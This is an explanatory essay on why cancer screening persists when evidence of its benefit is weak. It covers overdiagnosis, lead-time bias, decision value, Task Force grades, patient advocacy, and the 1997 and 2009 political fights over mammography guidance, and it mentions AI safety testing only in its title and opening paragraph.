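# Why medical screening continues when the evidence for it is weak, and whether AI safety testing could go the same way

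## What a screening test is for, and why it can survive without being useful

Medical screening tests people who have no symptoms, in order to find disease early. Examples include mammograms for breast cancer, colonoscopies for bowel cancer, and the blood test for prostate cancer that measures PSA, a protein the prostate makes. Some screening saves lives, but some continues for years, with insurers paying for it and legislators writing it into law, even though trials found little net benefit or nobody ran a trial. *Case Study* (Schmaling and Kaplan, 2025), a book chapter on cancer screening, notes that some systematic reviews find little evidence for even the most common tests. To explain why such tests persist, we have to look at what the people who order, sell and pay for them stand to gain. The same question now arises about the tests that AI developers run on their models for dangerous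 capabilities.

### What screening finds

*A short guide to cancer screening* (World Health Organization, 2022) describes screening as a pathway in which a programme invites healthy people, tests them, follows up abnormal results, and treats any disease it finds. People benefit only at the treatment stage, if early treatment works better than late treatment would have, while the harms can start with the first test and fall mostly on people who were never ill. The guide contrasts screening with the early diagnosis of people who already have symptoms, which requires doctors to examine roughly one person for every few thousand that a screening programme would test.

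A false positive is an abnormal result in someone who does not have the disease, and a false negative is a normal result in someone who does. A test's sensitivity is the percentage of people with the disease who get an abnormal result, and its specificity is the percentage of people without the disease who get a normal one. A patient with an abnormal result wants to know the chance that they have the disease, which depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the disease is among the people tested.

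Lead time is the interval by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. It makes screening look better than it is. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms at 70 and kill him at 73. If a scan finds the cancer at 66 and treatment changes nothing, he still dies at 73, but his survival after diagnosis has risen from three years to seven. Deaths are therefore a better measure of a screening test than survival after diagnosis.

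Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death, such as a cancer the patient would not have noticed before dying of something else. *Screening and overdiagnosis* points out that the earlier a test detects disease, the more of these cases it will find. Nobody can tell at diagnosis which patients are overdiagnosed. According to *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, doctors therefore manage all cases found by screening in the same way, and overdiagnosed patients get the surgery, drugs and anxiety with no possible benefit.

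Researchers dispute how common overdiagnosis is. For breast screening, *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* gives published estimates ranging from under 5% to around 50%. A clean measurement would need a trial whose control group was never screened and which followed both groups until death or for more than two decades. No breast trial has met both conditions. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* cites research estimating that one in three breast cancers detected by population screening is overdiagnosed, but this is only one mid-range estimate among many. The Mayo Lung Project, a trial of lung screening, is a clearer example. Its screened group had 46 more cancers than expected from the comparison group, and better survival. *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results* reports Marcus and colleagues' interpretation that some of the extra tumours grew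 so slowly that the patients, many at high risk of other diseases, would have died of something else first.

### The Task Force's grades and free coverage

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts, judges whether preventive services do more good than harm. Its members grade each service on the size of its net benefit (benefit minus harm) and on how certain they are of it.

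| Certainty | Substantial net benefit | Moderate | Small | Zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

The Task Force advises doctors to offer services graded A or B. A C means offering the service to selected patients, depending on their circumstances and preferences, and a D means discouraging it. An I means the Task Force has too little evidence to judge, and is not a recommendation. The same test can have different grades for different ages. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* gives the example of bowel cancer screening, which has a B at ages 45 to 49, an A from 50 to 75 and a C above 75.

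The panel's members give more weight to outcomes that patients can feel, including death, than to intermediate ones such as a laboratory value. They care more about absolute than relative reductions in risk, so a test that cuts deaths from two in a thousand to one in a thousand counts as saving one life in a thousand, even though it also halves the risk. They do not accept expert opinion as a substitute for evidence, and they do not consider a service's financial cost when they grade it.

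The grades matter to more than doctors because Congress tied insurance coverage to them. The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, requires private health plans to cover every service graded A or B at no charge to the patient. The requirement is in the United States Code's *Coverage of preventive health services* (2011), which also makes an exception for the Task Force's mammography guidance of November 2009. Plans have at least a year to comply after a new recommendation, and the rule does not apply to older, "grandfathered" plans, according to the CDC, the federal public health agency. About 100 million privately insured people use free preventive services each year, according to KFF's *Kennedy v. Braidwood*.

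Members of the V-BID Center, a group that studies insurance design, concluded in a literature review that abolishing patients' charges increases the use of preventive services, especially among people with low incomes. When some Medicare plans introduced charges for mammograms in the early 2000s, fewer women had them, according to the L.A. Times opinion article *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026).

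The law sets only a minimum for coverage, though. A test graded C, D or I has no guarantee of free coverage, but insurers may still pay for it and doctors may still order it.

Because so much depends on the Task Force's letter grades, people fight over who awards them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the coverage rule. It also confirmed that the Health Secretary can dismiss Task Force members at will and block their recommendations, as *ACA Preventive Services Are Back at the Supreme Court* (Sobel, Salganicoff and Felix, 2025) explains. In September 2026 the Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., filled half the seats at once, and several of the new members were specialists. *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members on federal task force* (Stein, 2026) reported the fear that specialists favor more mammograms and colonoscopies than patients need. The new panel first met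 in November. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026), a commentary by a health research group, found that members still pressed the question of whether a service helps people who are well. But the three draft recommendations they considered came from the old panel, so it is too early to know how the new one will grade.

### Three kinds of weak evidence

"The evidence is weak" can mean that nobody has run a proper trial. The benefit may then be large, nil or negative, and the Task Force issues an I statement. AcademyHealth describes an example from the November meeting, where invited experts argued for expanded screening on the grounds that good tests exist and timely treatment matters. Members asked whether screening improves long-term outcomes in people who are not already at raised risk, and the experts acknowledged that the evidence is limited.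 A good test and a good treatment do not guarantee a good screening programme, because the extra people it reaches may be those with the least to gain.

It can also mean that researchers ran the trial and found no benefit. In that case the evidence itself is strong, but it doesn't support using the test. The panel gives a D grade if it is at least moderately certain that the net benefit is zero or worse.

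Trials may instead show a real benefit that harm nearly cancels, which is the situation a C grade describes. More data will not necessarily settle whether to screen, since two people who agree on every number can differ on how many needless biopsies one avoided death is worth. Prostate screening is a close call of this kind. HealthDay's *Guidelines Updated for Prostate Cancer Screening* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Cancer Society recommended a PSA test every two years for average-risk men aged 50 to 69, but called the balance uncertain at 70 to 74. The society also wanted men to know before the test that doctors would at first only monitor a low-risk cancer, so its advice to test depends partly on what doctors do with the result.

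These three situations match the letters I, D and C only roughly. Tests also get an I when their trials contradict each other, and a D when they have a benefit but their harms outweigh it.

### Decision value

The prostate guideline points to a general principle: a test improves health through the actions that follow from its result. Decision theorists have a formula for this. Call it the decision value of the test:

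**Decision value = Σ P(r) × max E[U(a) | r] − max E[U(a)]**

Here r is a possible result, P(r) is its probability, a is an action such as treating or waiting, and E[U(a)] is the expected utility of that action, the probability-weighted average of how well things turn out. The first term is the expected utility of the best action given each result, averaged over the results according to their probabilities. The second term is the expected utility of the best action without the test. If the same action is best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the decision value is zero.

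Suppose, for example, that 1% of the people tested have a disease. Treatment improves a sick person's health by 10 units and reduces a healthy person's health by 1 unit through side effects. For someone with probability p of disease, the average benefit of treatment is 10p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. Without a test, it is best to treat nobody, since 1% is far below that threshold.

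If 1,000 people take a test with 80% sensitivity and ten of them are sick, eight of the ten will test positive. The test's specificity determines how many of the 990 healthy people also test positive.

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people with a positive result | 8 | 8 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 99 | 49.5 |
| Chance of disease after a positive | 7.5% | 13.9% |
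| Chance of disease after a negative | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Effect of treating every positive, per person tested | −0.019 units | +0.0305 units |
| Decision value | 0 | 0.0305 units |

At 90% specificity, a positive result raises the chance of disease more than sevenfold, to 7.5%, but this is still below the 9.1% threshold at which the doctor should act differently. The test is therefore useless for this decision, though many people would call it accurate. At 95% specificity, a positive result raises the chance above the threshold, so the test is worth having. The break-even specificity is about 91.9%.

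The formula never gives a negative number, because a doctor who knows the odds can ignore the result. In practice, few doctors will tell a patient to ignore an abnormal result. If they treat every positive, the 90% test loses 0.019 units per person, so its decision value as used is negative. Any injury from the test itself lowers that value further.

Overdiagnosis can make even the better test harmful. At 95% specificity, the gain is 30.5 units per 1,000 people. Each of the eight sick people who turns out to be overdiagnosed loses 1 unit instead of gaining 10, which lowers the total by 11. If two of the eight are overdiagnosed, the gain falls to 8.5 units, and if three are, the test does net harm. Published estimates of overdiagnosis for breast cancer range from 5% to 50%, so careful people can disagree about whether a programme is worthwhile.

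### The tester's own sum

So far the sum has counted only the patient. The person or organisation that orders or performs the test does a different one, and performs the test when:

**decision value to the tester + cover value + income > cost to the tester**

Decision value to the tester is the part of the patient's gain or loss that the tester cares about, which for a conscientious family doctor may be all of it. Cover value is the protection from blame or lawsuits that the tester gains by testing, whatever the result. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* gives a reason to expect cover value to be large, because patients worry about a missed diagnosis and know much less about overdiagnosis. Doctors therefore hear about cancers that nobody tested for, but seldom about cancers that didn't need to be found. Income is the fee plus earnings from the work that abnormal results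 bring in. The cost to the tester is staff time and equipment, excluding the patient's biopsy and the insurer's bill.

In the 90% test example, a doctor who treats every positive and feels the patient's loss in full counts that loss as −0.019. Suppose the fee and the cover are each worth 0.02 units to this doctor, and the time is worth 0.01. The left side comes to 0.021, which is more than the time is worth, so the doctor tests even though patients are worse off on average. If either the fee or the cover is removed, the left side falls to 0.001 and the testing stops. The numbers are made up, but they show why a disappointing trial may change so little, since a trial affects only the first term. The patient might still refuse, but free coverage removes the most ordinary reason for refusing.

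Ritual testing is testing that people keep up for its cover value, income or symbolism even though its decision value is zero or negative. Symbolism matters most when the tester is a public body or a charity, because offering a test can be a way to show concern. In Europe, WHO reports a worrying increase in screening without an evidence base, which it attributes partly to commercial interests and partly to limited awareness of the harms.

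A screening test that helps patients is not a ritual just because someone profits from it. The health system Kaiser Permanente in Northern California began mailing a home test for bowel cancer to every member aged 50 to 75 who was due for screening. According to the L.A. Times article, the death rate from the disease fell between 2009 and 2019 from 54 to 21 per 100,000 among Black members and from 33 to 19 among white members. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so screening may not account for the whole fall.

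The definition also needs care where nobody has run a trial. An I statement means that the test's decision value is unknown, so it may turn out to be positive. Someone who offers such a test is making a bet, perhaps a reasonable one. It is fair to call this ritual testing only if they keep offering the test after evidence has come in against it, or try to prevent such evidence from being gathered.

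Finally, patients can benefit from a result that doesn't change their treatment. Someone who learns of an incurable disease may retire early or put their affairs in order, and the formula can include these benefits if its list of actions is wide enough. Reassurance is also a real benefit, but a person can value it without doing anything differently, so it has to be added separately, along with the fear a result can cause. In the example with 90% specificity, 893 people in 1,000 get a normal result, which raises their chance of being healthy from 99% to 99.8%, and 99 healthy people are frightened by a false positive.

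## How screened patients and campaign groups build support for screening

Screening creates its own supporters. When doctors test healthy people, they find more disease and find it earlier, so a larger share of patients are alive five years after diagnosis. Those patients credit the test for their survival. Some of them join or found groups that campaign for wider testing, and if the campaign succeeds, doctors find still more disease. This can happen even if the programme saves few lives or none.

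### How survival can rise when nobody lives longer

Five-year survival is the percentage of patients who are alive five years after diagnosis. Screening can raise it without delaying any deaths, as Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) show in *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?*. One of their two examples involves lead time, which is how much earlier screening finds the cancer. If a group of patients all die of cancer at 70, diagnosing them at 60 instead of 67 raises five-year survival from 0% to 100%.

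The second example relies on overdiagnosis. Without screening, doctors diagnose 1,000 people with progressive cancer, and 400 of them are alive five years later. With screening, doctors also diagnose 2,000 people whose cancers would never have progressed.

| | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| People diagnosed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Alive after five years | 400 | 2,400 |
| Dead after five years | 600 | 600 |
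| Five-year survival | 40% | 80% |

If N people have progressive cancer, S of them survive five years, and screening adds D overdiagnosed people, five-year survival is (S + D) / (N + D). This rises towards 100% as D grows, while the number of deaths, N − S, stays the same. The death rate also stays the same, because it divides deaths by the whole population. Wegwarth and colleagues cite a National Cancer Institute committee's conclusion that lower mortality in a randomised trial is the only statistic that reliably proves a screening test saves lives.

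Politicians have also misread survival rates. While running for US president in 2007, Rudy Giuliani said his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States and would have been only 44% in England (Gigerenzer, 2009, *Making sense of health statistics*). The two countries had basically the same death rate from the disease. American doctors used the PSA test widely and British doctors did not, so American figures included many more early and harmless cancers. Overdiagnosis alone could produce a gap of that size: if 440 of 1,000 patients survive five years, adding 2,000 overdiagnosed men who all survive raises the survival rate from 44% to 81%.

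British politicians were also misled by survival rates, in this case for colon cancer. Official statistics put five-year survival at 60% in the United States and 35% in Britain, and Tony Blair, then prime minister, set a target of raising survival rates by 20% over ten years. But death rates were about the same in both countries. Gigerenzer also cites research on the 20 most common solid tumours that found no correlation between five-year survival and mortality.

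Many of the doctors who might correct this error share it. Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed 412 US primary care doctors and gave them two descriptions of screening for an unnamed cancer, as if they concerned two different tests. Both used real data on prostate cancer. In one description, screening raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and 69% of the doctors said they would definitely recommend it. In the other, screening cut deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people, and only 23% said they would. Almost half (47%) thought that finding more cancers in screened populations proves that screening saves lives. When the doctors learned that the second test also raised diagnoses from 27 to 46 per 1,000, 62% became more likely to recommend it, although some of the extra cases may have been overdiagnosed.

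The scenarios were hypothetical, and the researchers told the doctors nothing about harms. An increase of 31 percentage points also looks more impressive than 0.4 fewer deaths per 1,000, so part of the difference may come from the size of the numbers. But about as many doctors accepted survival data as proof (76%) as accepted mortality data (81%), and those answers don't depend on the size of the numbers.

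### The popularity paradox

Angela Raffle and Muir Gray, two British public health doctors, wrote in their 2007 textbook on screening that the more overdiagnosis and overtreatment a programme causes, the more people believe they owe it their health or their life. They called this the popularity paradox. In *Screening*, a review of the book, Miller (2008) thought prostate cancer was a particularly clear case.

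The paradox arises because nobody can identify an overdiagnosed patient. A woman whose harmless tumour shows up on a mammogram hears that she has cancer, has surgery, and is well ten years later. She and her doctor would have seen the same good outcome if the mammogram had saved her life, so she has no reason to doubt that it did.

Many women can credit mammography with saving their lives even if it saved only a few of them. Science-Based Medicine's *The mammography wars heat up again* (2012), an article by a breast cancer surgeon, reports that doctors have to screen 838 women aged 50 to 70 over six years to prevent one death from breast cancer. In doing so, they find 18 invasive cancers and six cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. On average, one of these 24 women owes her life to screening. The other 23 would have survived anyway, will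 die of the disease despite screening, or had something that would never have troubled them. Each survivor can sincerely say that a mammogram saved her, and any one of them may be right.

People harmed by screening rarely campaign against it, because few of them know that it harmed them. A man left incontinent by surgery for a harmless cancer will probably think he had to accept this to stay alive. The extra diagnoses also make the disease look more common. *Focusing on overdiagnosis as a driver of too much medicine* describes how this makes people feel more at risk and makes the case for screening seem stronger.

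Miller found that men whose cancers were detected by PSA tests, along with their relatives and urologists, tended to join groups that advocated the test. People who pointed out the lack of evidence, including Miller, met with great hostility. A large European trial later reported that PSA screening reduced deaths from prostate cancer, so some of those men may have been right that the test helped them. An American trial published at the same time found no reduction.

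Some doctors reject the idea of overdiagnosis altogether. KevinMD's *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis* (2026) quotes the radiologist Daniel Kopans, who calls it a myth invented by people who "provide no care for women with breast cancer." But a doctor who treats every tumour never sees what would have happened without treatment, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups, as in the Mayo Lung Project. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* reports that some professionals accept that overdiagnosis happens but say that women don't regard it as a harm.

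### What the public wants

Surveys give that second objection some support. For *Enthusiasm for cancer screening in the United States*, Schwartz and colleagues (2004) telephoned 500 American adults between December 2001 and July 2002. The women were 40 or older, the men were 50 or older, and none had a history of cancer. Of those who answered, 87% thought routine cancer screening is almost always a good idea, and 74% thought finding cancer early saves lives most or all of the time.

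Bad experiences hardly changed these views. Thirty-eight percent of respondents had received at least one false positive, and more than 40% of this group called the experience very scary or the scariest time of their lives. Yet 98% were glad they had taken the test. False positives can therefore win a programme supporters, because a patient who is frightened and then cleared feels relief and may conclude that the doctors were thorough.

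Many respondents also wanted information they couldn't use. Two-thirds would take a test for cancer even if nothing could be done about the result, and 56% wanted to be tested for cancers so slow-growing that they would never cause problems. When asked to choose, 73% preferred a free full-body CT scan to $1,000 in cash. The cash was hypothetical, which made it easier to turn down, but the answers suggest that many people value a test for more than its effect on treatment.

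According to AcademyHealth, researchers in a later survey in the BMJ, a British medical journal, explained that overdetection (another word for overdiagnosis) can have negative consequences and asked how many cases people would accept among 1,000 people screened. The median answer was 113 if screening saved one life and 313 if it saved five. Mammography is well within those limits, since in the example of 838 women, at most 23 could be overdiagnosed for each death prevented, and the true number is lower.

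These answers are at best a rough guide. At the rate of 113 cases to save one life, people should accept 565 to save five, but the median answer for five was little more than half that. People find it hard to put a number on this choice, and a survey question can't convey what months of treatment for a harmless tumour are like. Still, people who had just read about overdiagnosis were very tolerant of it, which critics have to explain if they say that nobody who understood it would choose screening.

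People may also tolerate the harms of screening because they play them down. In interviews for *Defining the information needs of lung cancer screening participants*, some participants seemed reluctant to acknowledge harms, saying that they were very rare or that no test is perfect. Health professionals in the same study said they sometimes had to dissuade people from tests likely to do more harm than good.

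### The Komen advertisement

Susan G. Komen for the Cure, the world's largest breast cancer charity, made the pink ribbon famous. In October 2011, during Breast Cancer Awareness Month, it ran advertisements that urged women to get screened and said early detection saves lives. According to WBUR's *Taking on the pink juggernaut* (2012), the advertisements told women that the key to surviving breast cancer was "you". They also said that five-year survival was 98% when the cancer was caught early and 23% when it was not.

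Woloshin and Schwartz (2012), in *How a charity oversells mammography*, objected that Komen's advocacy went far beyond the evidence. The two survival figures compare women at different points in the course of the disease, so lead time and overdiagnosis inflate the gap between them. A woman deciding whether to have mammograms needs to know how much they change her chance of dying of breast cancer. Science-Based Medicine reproduces the two critics' estimates:

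| Age | Ten-year risk of dying of breast cancer without screening | With screening | Deaths prevented per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 0.35% | 0.30% | 5 |
| 50–59 | 0.53% | 0.46% | 7 |
| 60–69 | 0.83% | 0.56% | 27 |

A reader of the advertisement could easily have thought that a mammogram improved her chance of survival by 75 percentage points. The actual improvement for a woman in her fifties was 0.07 points. Woloshin told WBUR that the advertisement was propaganda, but agreed that routine mammograms can save lives.

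Live Science's *Pro-Mammogram Statistics Draw Challenge* reported Komen's reply that mammography is imperfect but is the best widely available way to detect breast cancer. That is a reasonable defence of mammography, but it doesn't justify the survival figures. The surgeon who wrote the Science-Based Medicine article, who disclosed that he worked with his local Komen affiliate, made a better case for the charity. He agreed that the advertisement used the wrong statistics, but noted that Komen's website gave mainstream advice, set out the disagreement about screening women in their forties, and mentioned overdiagnosis. He suspected that Komen had made an honest mistake, since many doctors also misread survival figures.

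He also pointed out that small individual benefits add up. A 15% reduction in breast cancer deaths, an estimate he took from a review of the trials, would save roughly 6,000 American women a year. Komen could have campaigned honestly on that number, but it would have been harder to turn into a slogan about each reader's own benefit.

### Breast-density notices

Patients can be as persuasive when screening has missed their disease as when it seems to have saved their lives. In 2004 doctors found advanced breast cancer in Nancy Cappello, a Connecticut woman whose mammogram had been normal only weeks before. She then learned that she had dense breasts, which contain more glandular and fibrous tissue and less fat. Dense tissue can hide tumours because both look white on a mammogram, and it also raises the risk of cancer. Radiologists routinely recorded breast density in their reports to other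 doctors, but nobody had told Cappello about hers.

Cappello founded a group called Are You Dense to change this, and in 2009 Connecticut passed the first law requiring a notice to patients. More than 30 states followed. Congress took up the issue in 2019, and since September 2024 a federal rule has required mammography centres to tell every woman whether her breasts are dense. Centres also tell women with dense breasts that further imaging may help to find cancers and that they should talk to their doctor.

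Cappello had been denied information about her own body that affected whether she could trust her test result. That is a good argument for the notice, whether or not it reduces deaths. But the health benefit depends on what women do after reading it, and the evidence on this is thin. Ultrasound and MRI find cancers that mammograms miss. In a Dutch trial among women with extremely dense breasts, offering MRI halved the number of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, from 5 to 2.5 per 1,000 women. This is encouraging because many of these cancers grow fast, but the trial did not establish whether MRI prevents deaths.

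In 2024 the Task Force gave an I grade, meaning insufficient evidence, to extra ultrasound or MRI for women with dense breasts and a normal mammogram. Nearly half of women over 40 have dense breasts, and most of them are not in the extremely dense group that the Dutch researchers studied. A moving story and a fair complaint led legislators to require a warning for tens of millions of women well before anyone knew whether the scans it points them towards would help them live longer. The scans may turn out to be worthwhile, so this is not ritual testing.

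Cappello's case also shows why campaigns nearly always push for more or better testing. A woman whose cancer was found by a mammogram wants others to have mammograms, and one whose cancer was missed wants them to have a better test. Very few people can tell a legislator that a test found a cancer they would have been better off not knowing about.

### The British campaign for prostate screening

A similar campaign in Britain met more resistance. In November 2025, the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, published draft advice to offer prostate screening only to men with harmful variants of the BRCA1 or BRCA2 genes. Its final advice, in May 2026, was narrower. LBC's *Health chiefs reject calls for mass prostate cancer screening for all men* reports that the committee dropped BRCA1 because of new data. The committee recommended a test every two years for men aged 45 to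 61 who have a BRCA2 variant and a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer, a group of only a few thousand.

The committee's chairman, Sir Mike Richards, accepted that screening slightly reduces deaths from prostate cancer but said it does not improve overall survival. His main concern was that doctors still can't reliably tell which prostate cancers need treatment, and that treatment can leave men incontinent or impotent. He added that overdiagnosis remained high even though men now have an MRI scan before a biopsy.

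His point about overall survival deserves some caution. Prostate cancer causes a small share of all deaths, so even a worthwhile reduction in prostate cancer deaths would be hard to detect in total deaths. Lung cancer screening has the same problem. According to *Less is more*, it reduces deaths from lung cancer but doesn't measurably change total deaths after ten years. The argument about harm from unnecessary treatment is stronger because it doesn't depend on detecting such a small difference.

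David Cameron, the former prime minister, was among the best-known critics. Quinn reports in *Prostate cancer screening rationed as David Cameron slams health bosses* that Cameron, who had been treated for prostate cancer, urged the health secretary to reject the advice. Cameron said screening was essential because his own cancer had caused no symptoms. His story fits the popularity paradox. Early treatment may have saved his life, but his recovery can't show that it did, and other men can learn little from it about their own odds.

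Cameron also argued for a targeted programme for all high-risk men, although the news coverage presented him as an advocate of universal screening. He objected that an older Black man with a family history of prostate cancer could still go without routine screening. Black men are about twice as likely as other men to get the disease, so a positive result is more likely to be correct for them. But their higher risk doesn't show how many of the extra cancers need treatment, and the committee was uncertain whether screening this group would do more good than harm.

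Ministers accepted the advice and funded research to resolve the uncertainty. Clarke reports in *All black men aged 45-74 to be offered screening for prostate cancer* that the government set aside £20 million so that eligible Black men in that age group could join Transform, a large trial of prostate screening. The expansion will go ahead only if the first stage of the trial succeeds, so the headline overstates the policy. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, said the issue was personal for him because two of his brothers were living with prostate cancer.

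Chris Booth, a retired urologist who founded the men's health charity Chaps, thought a trial was not enough. In North East Connected's *Prostate cancer specialist accuses government of "ignoring evidence" over screening decision*, he says the European Union endorsed prostate screening in 2022, several European countries are introducing programmes, and men will die because of delay. He is right about the danger of waiting if screening works as well as he believes, but if it leads to many needless operations, a national programme would spread that harm as quickly as any benefit and be much harder to stop than a trial.

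The campaign has continued since the decision. Prostate Cancer Research (2026), a charity whose website invites supporters to contact their MP, announced in November that Lammy had become its ambassador and was backing wider targeted screening for high-risk men. A month earlier, the charity had reported in *Prostate cancer debate puts pressure on Government to set out next steps* (2026) that ministers faced new demands for a plan. Campaigners can now also cite the American Cancer Society, which came out in favour of regular PSA testing, also in November (Shroff, 2026, *American Cancer Society Updates Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines*).

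### Who funds the groups, and which of them want less screening

Money can make a group slower to change its mind, though it doesn't explain all of this advocacy. Komen designed and paid for its 2011 campaign itself, and Live Science reports that the charity had by then raised over $1.9 billion for awareness, research and patient support. A charity that has told donors for decades that early detection saves lives has a lot to lose by qualifying that message. Many large patient groups also accept money from companies that make drugs or medical devices, which gives those companies allies in policy debates. A donation doesn't prove that a group changed its position to please the donor, since companies have good reason to fund groups that already agree with them.

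Some campaign groups help pay for evidence about screening. According to North East Connected, charities including Prostate Cancer UK are providing £26 million of the Transform trial's £60 million budget, and the government is providing the rest. The trial could undermine the case for wider screening, so the charities would not be funding it if they were defending a ritual.

Campaigners are also right that experts can't settle the question alone. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* points out that the benefits and harms of screening are measured in different units and often fall on different people, so weighing them involves a value judgement. But patients can only apply their own values if they have the right numbers. According to *Less is more*, the Dutch Council for Public Health and Society concluded that people generally hear too optimistic an account of screening's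 benefits and too little about overdiagnosis.

A few patient groups have made the same complaint. Woloshin and Schwartz note that the National Breast Cancer Coalition, a large American network of patient and professional organisations, held that there was too little evidence to recommend for or against universal mammography at any age. Breast Cancer Action, a smaller group that refuses money from companies that profit from cancer, has long criticised pink-ribbon marketing and its simple message about early detection. In 2009, both groups supported the Task Force when it advised women under 50 to discuss mammograms with their doctors instead of having them routinely. Plutynski (2012) says many other breast cancer activists dismissed that advice. The surgeon at Science-Based Medicine called the coalition's view of screening a minority opinion and said the coalition was far less well known than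 Komen.

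## How Congress overrode the 2009 mammography guidance

In November 2009 the Task Force stopped recommending routine mammograms for women in their forties. Seventeen days later the Senate voted to make insurers pay for them, and the health insurance law that Congress passed in March 2010 contained a clause setting the new advice aside. Two of the senators behind this, Olympia Snowe and Barbara Mikulski, had led a similar effort in 1997, after a different panel of experts reached much the same conclusion about mammograms.

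### The dispute of 1997

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), began advising women in their forties to have mammograms in 1989 and withdrew the advice in 1993. By then, according to *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey*, trials had failed to show a statistically significant fall in deaths among women under 50. NCI's advisory board had voted 14 to 1 to keep the guideline, but the director withdrew it anyway.

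NIH reopened the question in January 1997. It asked 12 outside experts, chaired by the epidemiologist Leon Gordis, to hear the evidence and write a statement, which it published as *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997). The panel reviewed eight randomised trials. In the first seven years, women in their forties who were offered mammograms died of breast cancer about as often as women who were not. After ten years or more, the screened groups had about 16% fewer breast cancer deaths (confidence interval 2% to 28%). On these figures, doctors would have to screen about 2,500 women regularly to extend one life. Up to three in ten women who started yearly mammograms at 40 would have an abnormal result within a decade, and mammograms missed up to a quarter of invasive cancers in this age group.

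The panel admitted that the trials could have understated or overstated the benefit of screening. The trials used older equipment, some women offered screening never came, and some in the control groups had mammograms elsewhere, so the real benefit could be larger. But many participants joined in their late forties and went on having mammograms after 50, and those later tests may account for some of the lives saved.

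Ten of the 12 members concluded that the data did not justify recommending mammograms to all women in their forties, and that each woman should decide for herself. The other two thought their colleagues had overstated the risks and wrote a minority report in favour of screening. All 12 agreed that insurers should pay for the test if a woman chose to have it. In 2010 Congress made it much harder to separate advice from payment as the panel had done.

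Gordis said nothing had prepared him for the venom of the response, according to Epi Monitor's *Review of Epidemiologic Data on Breast Cancer Screening Evokes Strong Reactions*. Richard Klausner, by then the director of NCI, told Congress that he agreed with the conclusion but that the draft understated the benefits and overemphasised the risks. Twelve days after the conference ended, the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution from Snowe and Mikulski (Senate Democrats, *Senate Roll Call Vote #00005*). The resolution urged NCI's advisers to consider restoring the old guideline or else to direct the public to other organisations' advice (Congressional Record, *Senate Resolution 47*, 1997). The senators cited two Swedish studies in which screening cut deaths by 36% and 44%, more than double the panel's pooled estimate.

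The resolution had no legal force, but Senator Arlen Specter had more leverage because he chaired the subcommittee responsible for NCI's budget. He held four hearings in February. *NCI Faced Pressure From Congress, HHS, White House, On Mammography Statement* (The Cancer Letter, 1997) cited sources who said he had threatened to call for Klausner's resignation unless NCI moved faster to endorse screening. Specter denied this, though he said on television that he had questioned whether the institute was spending its $2.3 billion properly. Mid-level officials in the White House and the health department also pressed NCI to copy the American Cancer Society, which had just started recommending annual mammograms from age 40.

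NCI gave way, at least partly, on 27 March, when its advisory board voted 17 to 1 to recommend mammograms every one to two years for women in their forties and Klausner accepted the advice. President Clinton welcomed the recommendation the same day and ordered federal health programmes to pay for the tests, Time reported. Kay Dickersin, an epidemiologist who had survived breast cancer, cast the only vote against. Other members said she objected to a late change that put the recommendation to screen ahead of the discussion of uncertainty.

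Several board members denied that politics had decided the matter, and their account has some support. They resisted pressure to recommend yearly mammograms, on the grounds that most of the trials had screened women every two years. The board had also favoured screening in 1993, without pressure from Specter. But it finished in one month, when its chair had expected to need two. One member, Ellen Stovall, said she would have liked more time and felt that public pressure had forced the announcement. According to Epi Monitor's *National Cancer Institute Ignores Advice of Consensus Panel on Mammograms*, the board had reviewed no new data since the January conference.

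Dickersin suggested that one reason for the hostility was a concern about insurance that had little to do with the trials. Without a recommendation, she thought, insurers might not cover mammograms for women who wanted them. In 1997 this was only a fear, since no federal law yet tied private insurance to expert advice on screening.

### What the Task Force advised in 2009

In its previous guidance, from 2002, the Task Force gave a B grade to mammograms every one to two years from the age of 40. On 16 November 2009 it kept the B grade for women aged 50 to 74, but recommended screening them every two years. It found too little evidence to judge screening from 75 onwards. It gave screening for women aged 40 to 49 a C grade. *Impact of the 2009 US Preventive Services Task Force Guidelines on Screening* quotes the Task Force's summary as recommending "against routine screening mammography" for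 this group.

A C grade means that the benefit is small, not that the evidence is weak, but it was easy to misread. Walker (2009), in *Senate Affirms Screening Mammography for 40-Year-Olds*, told readers that the grade meant there was limited evidence for the test, which is closer to the meaning of an I grade. Many women took the advice to mean they should not have mammograms at all.

The benefit was small mostly because women in their forties have a low risk of dying of breast cancer. *Facilitating informed decisions about breast cancer screening* puts the reduction in breast cancer deaths at about 15% for this group, against 20% to 30% for women aged 50 to 69. At such a low risk, a 15% reduction comes to the five fewer deaths per 10,000 women over ten years that Woloshin and Schwartz estimated. The Task Force weighed this benefit against unnecessary treatment, a small dose of radiation,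 and false positives, which bring anxiety, extra visits and biopsies. It chose the two-year interval because modelling favoured it over yearly screening, according to *Patient understanding of the revised USPSTF screening mammogram guidelines*.

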